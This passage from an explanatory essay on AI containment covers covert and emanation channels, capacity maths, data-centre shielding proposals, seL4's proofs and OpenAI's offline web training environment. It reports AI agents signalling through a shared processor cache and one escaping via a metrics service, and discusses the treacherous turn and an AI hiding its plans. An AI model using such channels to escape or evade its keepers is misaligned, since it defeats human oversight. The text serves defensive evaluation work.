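Getting software onto an isolated machine is often the hardest step for an ordinary attacker. A contained AI is already running there, so an evaluator should treat that step as at least partly complete. How complete depends on the sandbox, since a program with restricted access may be unable to control the components that the researchers' software could.

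The receiver is a bigger obstacle for the AI. In the published experiments, people built or programmed a receiver to recognise one particular signal, so the experiments provide almost no evidence about how often something nearby would respond usefully without that preparation.

Spies could set up a receiver for their own reasons. In 1962 an American officer in Japan, inspecting the area around his cipher centre, found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport perhaps a hundred feet away. It was gone the next day. The NSA also found that ordinary microphones, probably planted to record conversations, could pick up the sounds of cipher machines clearly enough for analysts to use. A laboratory with a valuable AI would attract similar attention. Someone outside could be listening even if the AI has no accomplice there, though a spy who records its signals will not necessarily help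 the AI.

Interference from thousands of machines could keep rates in a real server hall below the published ones, but the published rates are not upper limits. The fastest electromagnetic channel in the table, from 2020, is about sixty times as fast at point-blank range as the best one *LED-it-GO* listed three years earlier. A system that controlled a whole hall would also have far more energy available than the single desktop computers used in most of the experiments.

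Some relevant work is secret. In the released version of the NSA article, the sections headed "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies" are almost entirely blacked out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, based on more than 100 interviews. Harris and Harris consider it plausible that some governments can steal an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, directly through its emanations. They also report the opposing argument that such channels are too slow to carry the weights but could leak decryption keys that make the weights easier to reach. The passage supporting the claim of direct theft is redacted, so outsiders can't judge it. Harris and Harris do say they watched a live demonstration in which hackers reconstructed a small model's architecture from only its hardware's power consumption.

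The evidence is strong enough to show that an air gap alone does not prove that no information gets out. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the machine has no effect outside, because the researchers supplied the receivers themselves. An evaluator can use the evidence to decide what to measure around a particular machine, but should not use a laboratory rate to predict what that machine would leak.

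### Protections proposed for AI facilities

Most data centres have little protection against the signals their machines give off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on these emanations except for classified work.

The most detailed public proposal is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029. SL5 is the highest level in a 2024 RAND report and is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable intelligence services. The draft's contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

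The draft would put the most valuable models on a network with no outside connections, inside rooms built to the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. Many of its requirements match the classes in the table:

- Radio shielding around the rooms, and shielded racks for the machines that hold the models.
- Dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody can learn anything from the supply line.
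- Walls, floors and ceilings that absorb sound and have no gaps, including around pipes and ducts.
- No windows, except where safety codes require them, and then only sealed and shielded ones.
- No wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

A hardware limit would also cap how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. Because a model is enormous compared with the answers it normally sends, copying it out would take impractically long even if every other defence failed. The cap is a poor defence against a strategic sender, however, since a short message that causes harm might still get through. The cap applies to the planned connection, so emanations need their own controls.

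Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned AI models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat. They expect defences against spies to help a great deal against such models, but this version of their draft includes no measures specific to them. They also leave open how much the racks must weaken a signal, whether to isolate a rack, a room or a building, and how to separate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share. Under the draft, companies would certify their own sites, though Thiergart and colleagues question whether that provides meaningful assurance.

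AI racks raise the same difficulty as Bell's encased mixer. According to MIRI, some enclosures designed to the NSA specification cited in the draft reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, over a wide band of frequencies. That reduction is hard to achieve with AI racks because they need large openings for air, power and cables.

Published proposals differ on whether owners can add such protection to existing buildings. Harris and Harris say owners cannot, and recommend designing new sites with shielding, guarded zones, optical fibre in place of copper where possible, and a minimum distance between air ducts and sensitive equipment. They would also put research facilities far from cities, where spies can hide among ordinary businesses, and would involve intelligence agencies from the start.

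MIRI's survey argues that owners can retrofit a data centre with metal enclosures, filters, jamming and sensors, backed by unannounced inspections. It estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' cost. This excludes the guards and inspectors the scheme relies on. The estimate comes from a three-week research project, and its author expects governments would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the scheme.

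The two proposals have different aims. MIRI's would let countries check that a rival is keeping an agreement about how it uses AI chips, and the rival loses if inspectors catch it cheating once. The survey therefore accepts a leak of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, copying out a model of 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each would take over three years, but copying out a 256-bit encryption key would take about a twentieth of a second. A leak slow enough to protect the model may be too fast to protect the key, and a contained superintelligence might need even fewer bits than a key. An evaluator could use MIRI's components for containment, but would need a stricter limit on leaks.

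*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for a security standard developed in phases, starting from current best practices, and for public money to make AI chips more resistant to side-channel attacks. The US government has begun work on a standard but has not yet settled how it will address side channels. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft released in July, mentions side channels between customers who share hardware but leaves the building, its power and its cooling to a separate effort. The agenda for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for a lower security level.

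## Measuring how much a channel could carry

An evaluator who has found a channel needs to know how much it could carry before deciding whether to close it, slow it down or accept it. The usual measure is capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. Engineers state it in bits per second or in bits per use, where one use is a single signal, such as a light being on or off. Claude Shannon introduced the idea in 1948, when he founded information theory. He proved that a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below capacity, and that no code can do so above it.

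Suppose each signal is a 0 or a 1, and noise flips it with probability p, independently of the other signals. The capacity in bits per use is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), called the entropy, measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether noise has flipped a given signal. If p is 0, there is no uncertainty, and each use can carry one full bit. If p is 1/2, the received signal is no more informative than a coin toss, and the capacity is zero. For p = 0.1, H(p) is about 0.47, so C is about 0.53 bits per use. At two uses per second, the capacity is about 1.06 bits per second.

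A sender can reduce errors by repeating each bit, but this lowers the transmission rate. If the sender sends each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. Sending each bit five times brings it below 1 percent, but the sender then transmits only one bit in every five uses of the channel, and greater accuracy requires still more repetition. Shannon showed that a code that spreads many bits over a long block of signals can reach any level of accuracy while staying close to 0.53 bits per use.

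The formula also quantifies Lampson's point that an effect, however small, can carry a message. If noise flips 49 percent of the signals, the received signals look almost random, but a channel used twice a second can still carry about one bit every half hour.

### Where the numbers come from

Capacity is easy to calculate given p and the number of uses per second, but both depend on assumptions about what else is happening in the system. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) illustrates this with a machine that consists of a single switch. Three users can flip the switch, and one of them, the receiver, occasionally looks at it. The sender signals by flipping the switch or leaving it alone, and the third user's flips are noise. If the receiver has no idea whether the third user has flipped the switch an odd or even number of times, the capacity is zero. If the receiver knows, the capacity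 is one bit per look. The machine fails the noninterference test in both cases because the test ignores how the third user is likely to behave.

Millen's result is a reason to be wary of counting other activity in a computer room as noise. That activity masks a signal only to the extent that the sender and receiver cannot predict or control it. Gligor therefore told evaluators to estimate the maximum rate as if there were no noise, nothing else were running, and the sender and receiver needed no time to synchronise. A busy system might cut the rate by as much as 75 percent, but nobody can guarantee that it will be busy. In the example with p = 0.1, ignoring the noise raises the estimate from 1.06 to 2 bits per second. That increase is small enough to accept, since evaluators then don't have to defend the figure of 0.1.

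Gligor calculated the speed of a real channel on a computer running Secure Xenix. The channel used a table of limited size, like the one in Multics. On average it took about 3 milliseconds to set the table, 12 to read it, and 6 for the processor to switch between the two programs and back. One bit therefore took about 21 milliseconds, which gives 47 bits per second. The channel that uses Unix's refusal to delete a directory that still contains files carried only about half a bit per second on the same machine, because its operations are much slower.

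Averages like these assume that 0s and 1s are equally common, which a clever sender can avoid if one of them takes longer to send. Suppose a 0 takes one tick of the clock and a 1 takes ten. An equal mixture carries one bit every 5.5 ticks, or 0.18 bits per tick. To find the capacity, an analyst counts N(t), the number of different messages that fit into t ticks, and works out what (log₂ N(t))/t approaches as t grows. Every message begins either with a 0, which leaves t − 1 ticks, or with a 1, which leaves t − 10, so

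N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 10).

N(t) eventually grows by about 20 percent per tick, so the capacity is 0.26 bits per tick, over 40 percent more than the simple average. Keepers who slow a channel by delaying only one of its two signals therefore reduce its capacity less than the simple average suggests.

### A hundred bits a second, and one

*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a section of the US Defense Department's Orange Book, classed any rate above 100 bits per second as high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and the department did not think a system should be called secure if it could leak information that fast. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, because slow channels arose from the basic design of shared systems, and slowing them further could be expensive and make the system worse for legitimate users. The department also wanted administrators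 to be able, where possible, to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

The guideline's upper limit came from the office equipment of the day, and its lower limit from what was practical for developers. Millen noted in 1999 that the equipment was teletype terminals, few of which remained, and that channels carrying thousands of bits per second through shared hardware had become nearly unavoidable. Gligor found no specific policy behind the limits and gave two examples to show that no single limit suits every system.

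In Gligor's first example, a computer holds 10,000 satellite images of farmland and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second. Each image is about two million bits, so the channel can leak 18 of them in an hour, less than 0.2 percent of the collection. Gligor thought this threat negligible. In his second example, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which stays in use for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second is more dangerous here, though it is 100,000 times slower, because it reveals a key in under 11 minutes. Gligor would have set the limit for that machine at 0.002 bits per second.

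MIRI's proposed limit for data centres had the same problem, since it would protect a model but not a key. The Orange Book's two limits give these times:

| Message | Size | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| About 1,800 words of plain text | 10.8 kilobytes | 1 day | 14 minutes |
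| Model weights | 1 terabyte | About 250,000 years | About 2,500 years |

### Leaking a model and leaking a sentence

AI companies have used the last row. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had already described the idea behind the hardware cap in the SL5 draft, and Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a preliminary version introduced in 2025. Thiergart and colleagues say their cap requires the weights to be much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the owner needs some other control.

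Compression can reduce the amount of data a thief needs to send, however. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) studied how far weights can be compressed if the thief is willing to retrain the damaged model afterward. They compressed a small model 16-fold with little loss of performance, and their measurements suggest that larger models might shrink a hundredfold or more. Over an ordinary network connection, that could shorten a theft from months to days. At 1 bit per second, a terabyte of weights compressed a hundredfold would still take about 2,500 years to send, so the conclusion about slow channels still holds.

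Defenders can use compression too. A server's cap can't be lower than the traffic its customers need. If they need a terabyte a day, a terabyte of weights could leave in a day. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* calculates that compressing the customers' text, and lowering the cap to match, would extend this to between five and ten days. The smaller the data is compared with the permitted traffic, the less a cap protects it. The paper also considers a 100-megabyte add-on that adapts a model to a particular task. On a server sending out a gigabyte a day, the add-on would be gone within a day even with compression.

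In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested how much a very short message can achieve, using two of Anthropic's models. The smaller one, Haiku, attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The larger one, Opus, answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. A receiver with its own copy of Haiku can work out what the questions were, so only the ten answers have to cross the boundary. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve, this procedure corrected 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

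The ten bits contributed less than these figures suggest. When Haiku answered its own questions, it corrected almost as many errors. Across the eight tests, the answers from Opus added at most about nine percentage points, and on two tests Haiku did slightly better without them. Opus could also see the correct solutions when it replied. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ten bits can transfer much expertise. But it fits Schroeder de Witt's point that shared knowledge lets a few bits convey more. Capable language models are widely available outside any box, so an evaluator should not assume that a receiver starts out ignorant.

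### The small message criterion

Capacity can mislead because it measures the rate a channel can sustain indefinitely, and a channel with zero capacity may still deliver a short message. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the example of a noiseless channel in which the first bit takes 1 tick to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), shrinks towards zero as n grows. The channel's capacity is therefore exactly zero, even though it delivers the first four bits without error in 15 ticks.

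If a tick is one second, ten bits take 17 minutes, twenty take 12 days and thirty take 34 years. The channel is too slow to leak a long file, but it would leak a four-digit code, which needs 14 bits, in about four and a half hours. Another of their channels also has zero capacity, even though it passes 100 bits perfectly in the first tick, because it passes only noise afterwards.

Moskowitz and Kang, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, proposed using a small message criterion alongside capacity. An owner uses it to specify what they will tolerate in terms of a message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. The owner can tighten the criterion for more sensitive information.

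For a contained AI, the keepers might decide that no more than 8 bits may leave in 30 days. Spread evenly, that is one bit every 90 hours, over 300,000 times slower than the rate the Orange Book accepted in most settings. The limit has to hold for the total over the period. An average rate is not enough, because a sender could use the whole allowance in the first second.

Fidelity matters because a message doesn't have to arrive perfectly to do harm. In the channel with p = 0.1, one signal conveys the correct answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Sending the signal five times takes two and a half seconds and makes the answer more than 99 percent reliable. Shannon's long codes and the difference between 0.53 and 1 bit per use are irrelevant to a message this short. The danger depends on whether the receiver would act on an answer that is probably right and, as with the few-bit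 policies for oracles, on how much harm that action could do.

### What a more capable sender changes

A superintelligence would presumably be very good at designing codes, which would bring its transmission rate closer to the channel's capacity but not above it. If engineers have measured 0.2 bits per second on a channel whose capacity is 1.06, better coding can multiply the rate by about five at most. Capacity is one of the few limits on an adversary that an evaluator can establish without knowing how intelligent the adversary is.

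*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to a server that runs a language model and may be hiding data in its answers. A checker examines the answers, so a cheating server must either risk being caught or send only answers that would pass. The number of answers that would pass limits how many bits the server can hide, whoever designed the code, just as a fixed list of permitted outputs would. The proof depends on some assumptions about trust and cryptography, and it limits only what the answers carry.

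The weak point is the assumption that the capacity really is 1.06. Capacity is a property of a mathematical model of the channel, and the sender doesn't have to follow the model. The figure of 1.06 is based on two signals a second, two kinds of signal, and noise that neither the sender nor the receiver can predict. If the sender can manage twenty signals a second with the same error rate, the capacity is ten times higher. If the receiver can distinguish four levels of brightness instead of the two the analyst assumed, each use can carry up to two bits. If the receiver can find out which signals the noise flipped, it can flip them back, and the capacity rises to one bit per use, as it did with Millen's switch.

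Physical signals raise a further difficulty, because their capacity depends on their strength. For a continuous signal in steady random noise, Moskowitz and Kang quote Shannon's formula

C = W log₂(1 + P/N),

where W is the bandwidth, or range of frequencies, P is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. (They used it to complain that the Orange Book says "bandwidth" when it means capacity.) With a bandwidth of 1 hertz and a signal as strong as the noise, the capacity is 1 bit per second. A signal fifteen times as strong as the noise gives 4. An evaluator who measures one computer at ordinary load and puts the result into this formula learns the capacity at that load, and a system able to make the equipment work harder may exceed it.

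A published laboratory rate, such as those for emanations, is a minimum for what the tested equipment can do, while a calculated capacity is a maximum if the model is right. The safest estimates use easily checked assumptions that favor the sender, such as Gligor's rule of ignoring noise or the fastest speed at which a component can physically change state. If the resulting number is too high to be useful, either the channel needs closing or the model needs better evidence.

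### Adding up slow channels

A sender with several channels can use them all at once. Gligor recommended adding their rates together as an approximation, and noted that the Orange Book didn't require developers to do so. A hundred channels of 0.9 bits per second would each fall below the Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second, but together they would carry 90. The sum is too high if the channels interfere with each other, for example because they all depend on the same processor. The evaluator should use the sum unless somebody has shown that they interfere.

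The amount a channel can carry also depends on how long it runs. In published experiments, heat carried 1 to 8 bits an hour, slow enough that some analysts leave it out. Over 30 days, that is 720 to 5,760 bits, enough for two to twenty-two 256-bit encryption keys. Leaving heat out is reasonable when the aim is to stop someone copying a model, but much less so when the keepers have decided that 8 bits is too many.

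The sum also leaves out undiscovered channels, whose rates are unmeasured and shouldn't be assumed to be zero. An evaluator can defend the claim "at most 0.4 bits per second through the eleven channels we identified", but the measurements don't support that limit for the whole box. Shortening the run would reduce what any steady channel could carry, whether or not anyone had found it. But it would do nothing about a channel like Moskowitz and Kang's second example, which delivers its 100 bits by the end of the first tick.

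## Closing channels by design, and what proofs cover

Slowing known channels does nothing about undiscovered ones, but a design change can close both kinds if it removes something that many channels depend on. If two programs never share a processor, they cannot signal through its cache, its scheduler or any part of it that nobody thought to check. Designers have several options, which remove different things and have different drawbacks.

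| Design choice | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | Every channel through a shared processor, memory or disk | Emanations, shared power and cooling | Extra machines, often idle |
| Fixed partitions of memory and time | Competition for whatever the designers divided | Anything they did not divide | Capacity that one side cannot lend to the other |
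| One-way link | Return signals on that link | Whatever travels in the permitted direction | Lost messages |
| Added noise or delay | Nothing, though it lowers the rate | A slower channel | Slower service for everyone |
| Removing a supporting service | Every route through that service | Routes through the services that remain | The work the service did |

### Sharing less

Separate hardware removes the most channels. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese news report, two of OpenAI's AI agents passed messages through a processor cache during a test. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer, but both virtual machines ran on one server. Putting the agents on different servers would have closed that route and every other route through the shared processor, including any that the testers missed. The drawback is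 that AI chips are expensive, and chips reserved for one box can't be used elsewhere when they are idle.

With fixed partitions, the operating system gives each program on a shared machine its own block of memory and its own regular turn on the processor, and never gives one program's share to another. Suppose two programs take turns of 10 milliseconds, and the confined one has only 2 milliseconds of work to do. An ordinary system would let the other program start early, which would leak how busy the confined one was. With fixed turns, the processor sits idle for the remaining 8 milliseconds, or 40 percent of each 20-millisecond cycle, and the other program starts at the same time however much work the confined one has.

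The division has to stay the same whatever the programs do, because a rule that adapts to them can itself leak. *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (Saltzer, 1975) shows this for the "high water mark" rule, which gives each new file the classification of the most secret file that the program creating it has read. The rule keeps secrets out of unclassified files, but it also makes a new file's classification depend on what the program has read. An outsider who expected to see the file and cannot find it therefore learns something about what the program has read.

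Keepers can also remove services that the confined system doesn't strictly need. OpenAI did some of this in 2026, when it removed "potentially vulnerable shared services" from its research systems (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Removing a service closes every route through it, including those that depend on undiscovered flaws. Keepers only have to decide which services they can do without, and don't have to estimate how clever the attacker is.

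### One-way links

An optical fibre with a lamp at one end and a light sensor at the other can carry data in only one direction. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz considered links that carry messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. Such a link is unreliable without acknowledgements, which are short replies confirming that a message arrived, because the sender cannot tell what to resend. But acknowledgements can make the link insecure, because the more secret system can encode information in how long it takes to reply. If it can choose between a short delay and a long one, a thousand acknowledgements can carry a thousand bits.

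Kang and Moskowitz's compromise was the Pump, a device that sits between the two systems. It passes messages upward and sends a controlled stream of acknowledgements back down. This limits the capacity of the timing channel without changing the average wait for an acknowledgement.

Keepers who send data into an AI's box face the same choice, with the AI in the place of the secret system. They can often do without acknowledgements by repeating each message. If a link loses one message in a hundred, independently, then all three copies of a message sent three times will be lost only once in a million. Tripling the traffic adds little load when it consists of a few questions a day.

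A one-way link out of the box doesn't protect the people who read the system's output, but it does block replies to the system over that link. Lampson's scheme for signalling with file locks needed such replies, so it used two extra locks to let the sender and receiver tell each other when they were ready. Feedback can still reach the system by another route, such as the keepers' next question.

### Noise, delay and Lipner's penalty

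If programs have to share something, designers can add noise to it. As Lampson's argument about faint effects implies, noise alone never quite closes a channel. In the earlier example, noise flips 49 percent of the signals, and a sender using the channel twice a second gets one bit through about every half hour. When the error rate p is this close to one half, the capacity is approximately

C ≈ 2.9 (1/2 − p)² bits per use.

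Halving the signal's advantage over chance therefore divides the capacity by four. If extra noise raises p to 49.5 percent, each bit takes about two hours to send.

Random delays have the same weakness. Suppose a reply takes 1 millisecond longer when a secret bit is 1, and designers add random delays that typically vary by 10 milliseconds. An observer who averages 100 replies reduces the variation to 1 millisecond and starts to see the difference. A fixed schedule is better. If the system always finishes within 30 seconds and sends every answer exactly 30 seconds after the question, the timing reveals nothing, but users also wait 30 seconds for answers that take 2 seconds to produce.

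Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that designers could close Lampson's storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. But closing the covert channel, which works through timing, "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty", he wrote.

That conclusion is weaker now. In 1975 many users had to share one expensive computer, and every idle turn wasted money. Today an ordinary computer is cheap enough to dedicate to one program, although a hall full of AI chips is not. The methods have improved too. Gernot Heiser wrote in the mailing-list thread *CPU design* that a defence called time protection slows a system no more than closing just the most easily exploited cache channels does. Heiser helped to develop that defence, so independent measurements on AI workloads would be better evidence.

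What counts as unreasonable also depends on what the owner fears. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A company willing to devote that much computing power to monitoring might accept a similar loss to close timing channels.

### What seL4's proof states

Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a specification, usually with a computer checking every step. A standard example is seL4, whose developers have a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few functions that need full control of the machine. It can also run virtual machines containing an ordinary system such as Linux.

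A further proof, completed in March 2013, concerns the flow of information and covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code rather than a simplified design. Whoever sets up the kernel divides the programs into partitions and specifies which partitions may send information to which others. The proof shows that, within the limits of the model, no partition can affect what another observes except along the permitted routes.

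The property is a variant of noninterference called intransitive noninterference, in which permissions do not combine. An AI may be allowed to send its output to a reviewing program, and that program may be allowed to send it outside, while the AI is still barred from sending anything outside directly. This would suit a box with a supervised output. But the theorem guarantees only that output passes through the reviewer, which might still forward a hidden message without detecting it.

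The developers had to change the kernel for the theorem to hold. *Verified information flow security*, a project page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that did the proof, explains that the original scheduler leaked information through its decisions about what to run. The proof therefore applies to a version of the kernel that uses fixed time partitions.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. Some items are code that the proofs leave out, including about 340 lines of assembly language on Arm processors and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. Others concern the hardware, which has to behave as the model predicts, within its operating conditions and free of tampering.

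The proofs also assume that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly, or that any other device that does so behaves properly. This seriously restricts their use for AI, because the chips that run large models normally access memory directly. The guarantee covers a machine with such chips only if somebody verifies the software that drives them. In *Stop the Leaks!*, Heiser (2018) also listed caches and multicore processors among the exclusions the developers were still working on.

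The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant information channel. "We know this not to be the case", seL4's developers write. In practice the proof covers all storage channels inside the kernel but no timing channels. The reason, according to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), is that the verification "has no concept of time". The model describes the machine's states and their order, so it treats two runs as identical even if a program receives the same answer after a microsecond in one and after a second in the other.

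### Time protection

Memory protection stops one program from reading or altering another's data. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) argued that operating systems should protect timing in the same way. They built a version for seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors.

A processor keeps traces of recent work, such as the data in its caches, and these traces affect how fast the next program runs. With time protection, the kernel either gives each partition its own share of the hardware that holds these traces or wipes that hardware whenever the processor switches partitions. The time spent wiping can also leak information, since it may take longer when there is more to wipe. If wiping takes between 5 and 40 microseconds, the kernel has to make every switch last 40 microseconds.

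A proof that this works has to show that the time a program takes cannot depend on anything another partition left behind, but it does not have to predict how many nanoseconds each instruction will take. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* describes a contract that the hardware would have to meet, and argues that a proof is achievable for any processor that meets it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) later formalized time protection and the hardware mechanisms it relies on, in terms that connect to seL4's existing proofs.

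Researchers were still extending the proof to the kernel's real code in late 2025. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, a student thesis, worked on one step, which is to prove that the kernel's C version uses only the memory addresses that an abstract version uses. Proving that the abstract version stays inside the right partition and that the C version behaves identically isn't enough, because using an address can leave a trace in a cache even if the program's results are correct.

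The larger difficulty is the hardware. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* notes that when Ge and colleagues tested their design, processors lacked the mechanisms needed to close the channels completely, even under the strictest policy, which keeps the partitions apart. Better software proofs cannot supply a missing hardware mechanism, so an evaluator offered time protection should ask which processor it runs on and who has checked that processor against the contract.

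### Valid proofs and faulty assumptions

The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, show that a proof can remain valid even when the machine can't be trusted. Modern processors predict what a program will do next, start the work early, and discard the results of wrong predictions. Spectre exploits traces that the discarded work leaves in the cache, so even harmless-looking code can leak secrets. Spectre did not expose a mistake in seL4's proof, because its model of the hardware included neither the predictions nor the timing differences that reveal them.

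Rowhammer is a flaw in memory chips, which store bits as small electrical charges packed closely together. A program that repeatedly accesses one row of cells can disturb the charges in a neighbouring row and flip bits there, even if it has no permission to write to that row. All of seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and Rowhammer violates that assumption.

Spectre threatens confidentiality, so it affects claims about information getting in or out. Rowhammer could also let a confined program alter data in another partition or in the kernel, and after that none of the kernel's guarantees would be reliable. An evaluator who classed both as "side channels" would underestimate Rowhammer.

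seL4's developers acknowledge that their predictions fail if a cosmic ray changes a bit in memory. Error rates for such accidents, like the ones davidad cited, leave out faults that a program causes deliberately, so the evaluator needs tests of the actual type of memory chip under hostile patterns of use.

AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs, which should reduce the work of verification. A small separate program can check such a proof, so people don't have to trust its author, but they still have to read the statement it proves. Millen's proof about the military kernel was correct but left out the disk quota. An AI asked to verify its own containment would have a reason to prefer a statement with a similar gap.

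seL4's list of assumptions could get shorter if proofs took less work. Its developers say that all the parts now taken on trust are verifiable in theory. Research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management elsewhere, and seL4's own team once verified an earlier version of the start-up code. Combining such results in one framework remains a scientific challenge, but AI could do much of the labour.

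A proof about software doesn't cover the chip the software runs on, however easy the proof is to produce. If a manufacturer published a processor's design, people could try to prove that the design meets the contract for time protection, but they would have to assume that the factory built the chip as designed and that its materials behave as expected. Somebody still has to test those assumptions by measurement. Automated tools like the one Oleksenko and colleagues used on processors make such tests easier, but not exhaustive.

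### OpenAI's stored web

Any one barrier may depend on a false assumption, so designers often use several. OpenAI did this when it redesigned its training environment after one of its models reached the internet in September 2026. *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced the design on October 23.

To teach its models to search, browse and operate websites, OpenAI saves and indexes real web pages and has the models practise on the copies instead of the live web. All reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its most advanced models now works this way. 林 (2026), in *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, reports that most evaluations also keep the models off the live internet.

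Saved web pages can support a claim of "no effect outside", because a model that fills in a form on a saved page changes nothing on the real site and gets no response from its owners. They do not support a claim of "no information in", because they contain information from the people who wrote them. Models also get no practice with anything the saved pages cannot reproduce, such as a site that changes hourly.

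Several layers enforce the separation:

1. A container limits which files and processes a program can reach.
2. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel, so a program that breaks out of the container does not thereby control the physical server.
3. Firewalls and identity controls surround the server, so that a program in control of it still cannot freely reach the internet or other internal systems.
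4. Monitoring looks for unauthorised activity, and staff can pause a run.

In August, OpenAI had set out the principle that compromising one task or supporting service should not, by itself, give access to the internet or to other internal networks. The company said that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

The environment keeps some outside connections. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers full isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs them. Huxiu lists metrics, logging and authentication among the reasons for keeping them. Each connection is a planned channel that a model might use for something else, and one agent in OpenAI's tests did get out through a metrics service. A one-way link might suit logs, which only need to be sent out,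 but authentication requires a reply.

The design also covers only part of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes as the protection during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and other safeguards after release. A successful containment claim for the training environment would therefore not cover the same model in use elsewhere.

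How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If four layers each had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. If there were also a 5 percent chance that a single weakness defeats all of them, the chance of total failure would rise to about 5 percent, and a fifth layer of the same kind would hardly reduce it. A container and a virtual machine that both rely on Linux may share a software flaw, and both run on the same processor and memory. An evaluator should look for such common causes before multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

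### The nuclear model

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) collects more than 50 ideas for containing AI and arranges them in a scheme modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant. Most of a plant's safety measures are meant to control the chain reaction. Sensors register a rise in neutrons and trigger rods that absorb them, and if the rods fail, water can absorb the neutrons instead. The concrete around the reactor and the 30-kilometre exclusion zone are weaker defences for when control has already failed.

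Turchin's scheme has four levels. The first is to design the AI so that it fails safely. The second is to limit its capabilities, stop it from improving itself, and shut it down at the "treacherous turn", when it begins to work against its owners. The third is to isolate it from the outside world, and the fourth is to stop it if it escapes. Most of the channels in a containment analysis belong to the third level, which Turchin did not want to be the main safeguard.

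The second level depends on catching the AI before it learns to conceal its plans. Turchin reasoned that an AI cannot hide its thoughts until it has decided to, so the decision itself might be visible briefly, possibly for only a millisecond. He preferred a design whose reasoning people can read, because most current neural networks are opaque.

He wanted to limit how often anyone used a powerful system. If an AI makes a catastrophic error once in 10,000 uses, people have about a 90 percent chance of getting through 1,000 uses safely, so a system asked only a modest number of questions may not need near-perfect safety. But the calculation assumes a constant risk per use, and a system that is waiting for the right moment could behave perfectly 999 times and cause a catastrophe on the next use.

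Turchin thought that many independent measures together might have a fairly high chance of containing an AI of about human level. He thought they might not contain a superintelligence, and concluded that they would work only if people used them to prevent one from arising. He also thought that an oracle with an IQ of 1,000, if such a score is meaningful, would be unsafe to run even once, whatever the question.

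His doubt is justified for the levels that require people to understand or outwit the system, and for any software barrier with undiscovered flaws. It is less convincing for a barrier that works whatever the program does, such as a missing cable. The reactor analogy also makes layered defence look stronger than it is, because neutrons, unlike a superintelligence, do not search for a fault that several layers share.

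## Testing the boundary and estimating what the tests missed

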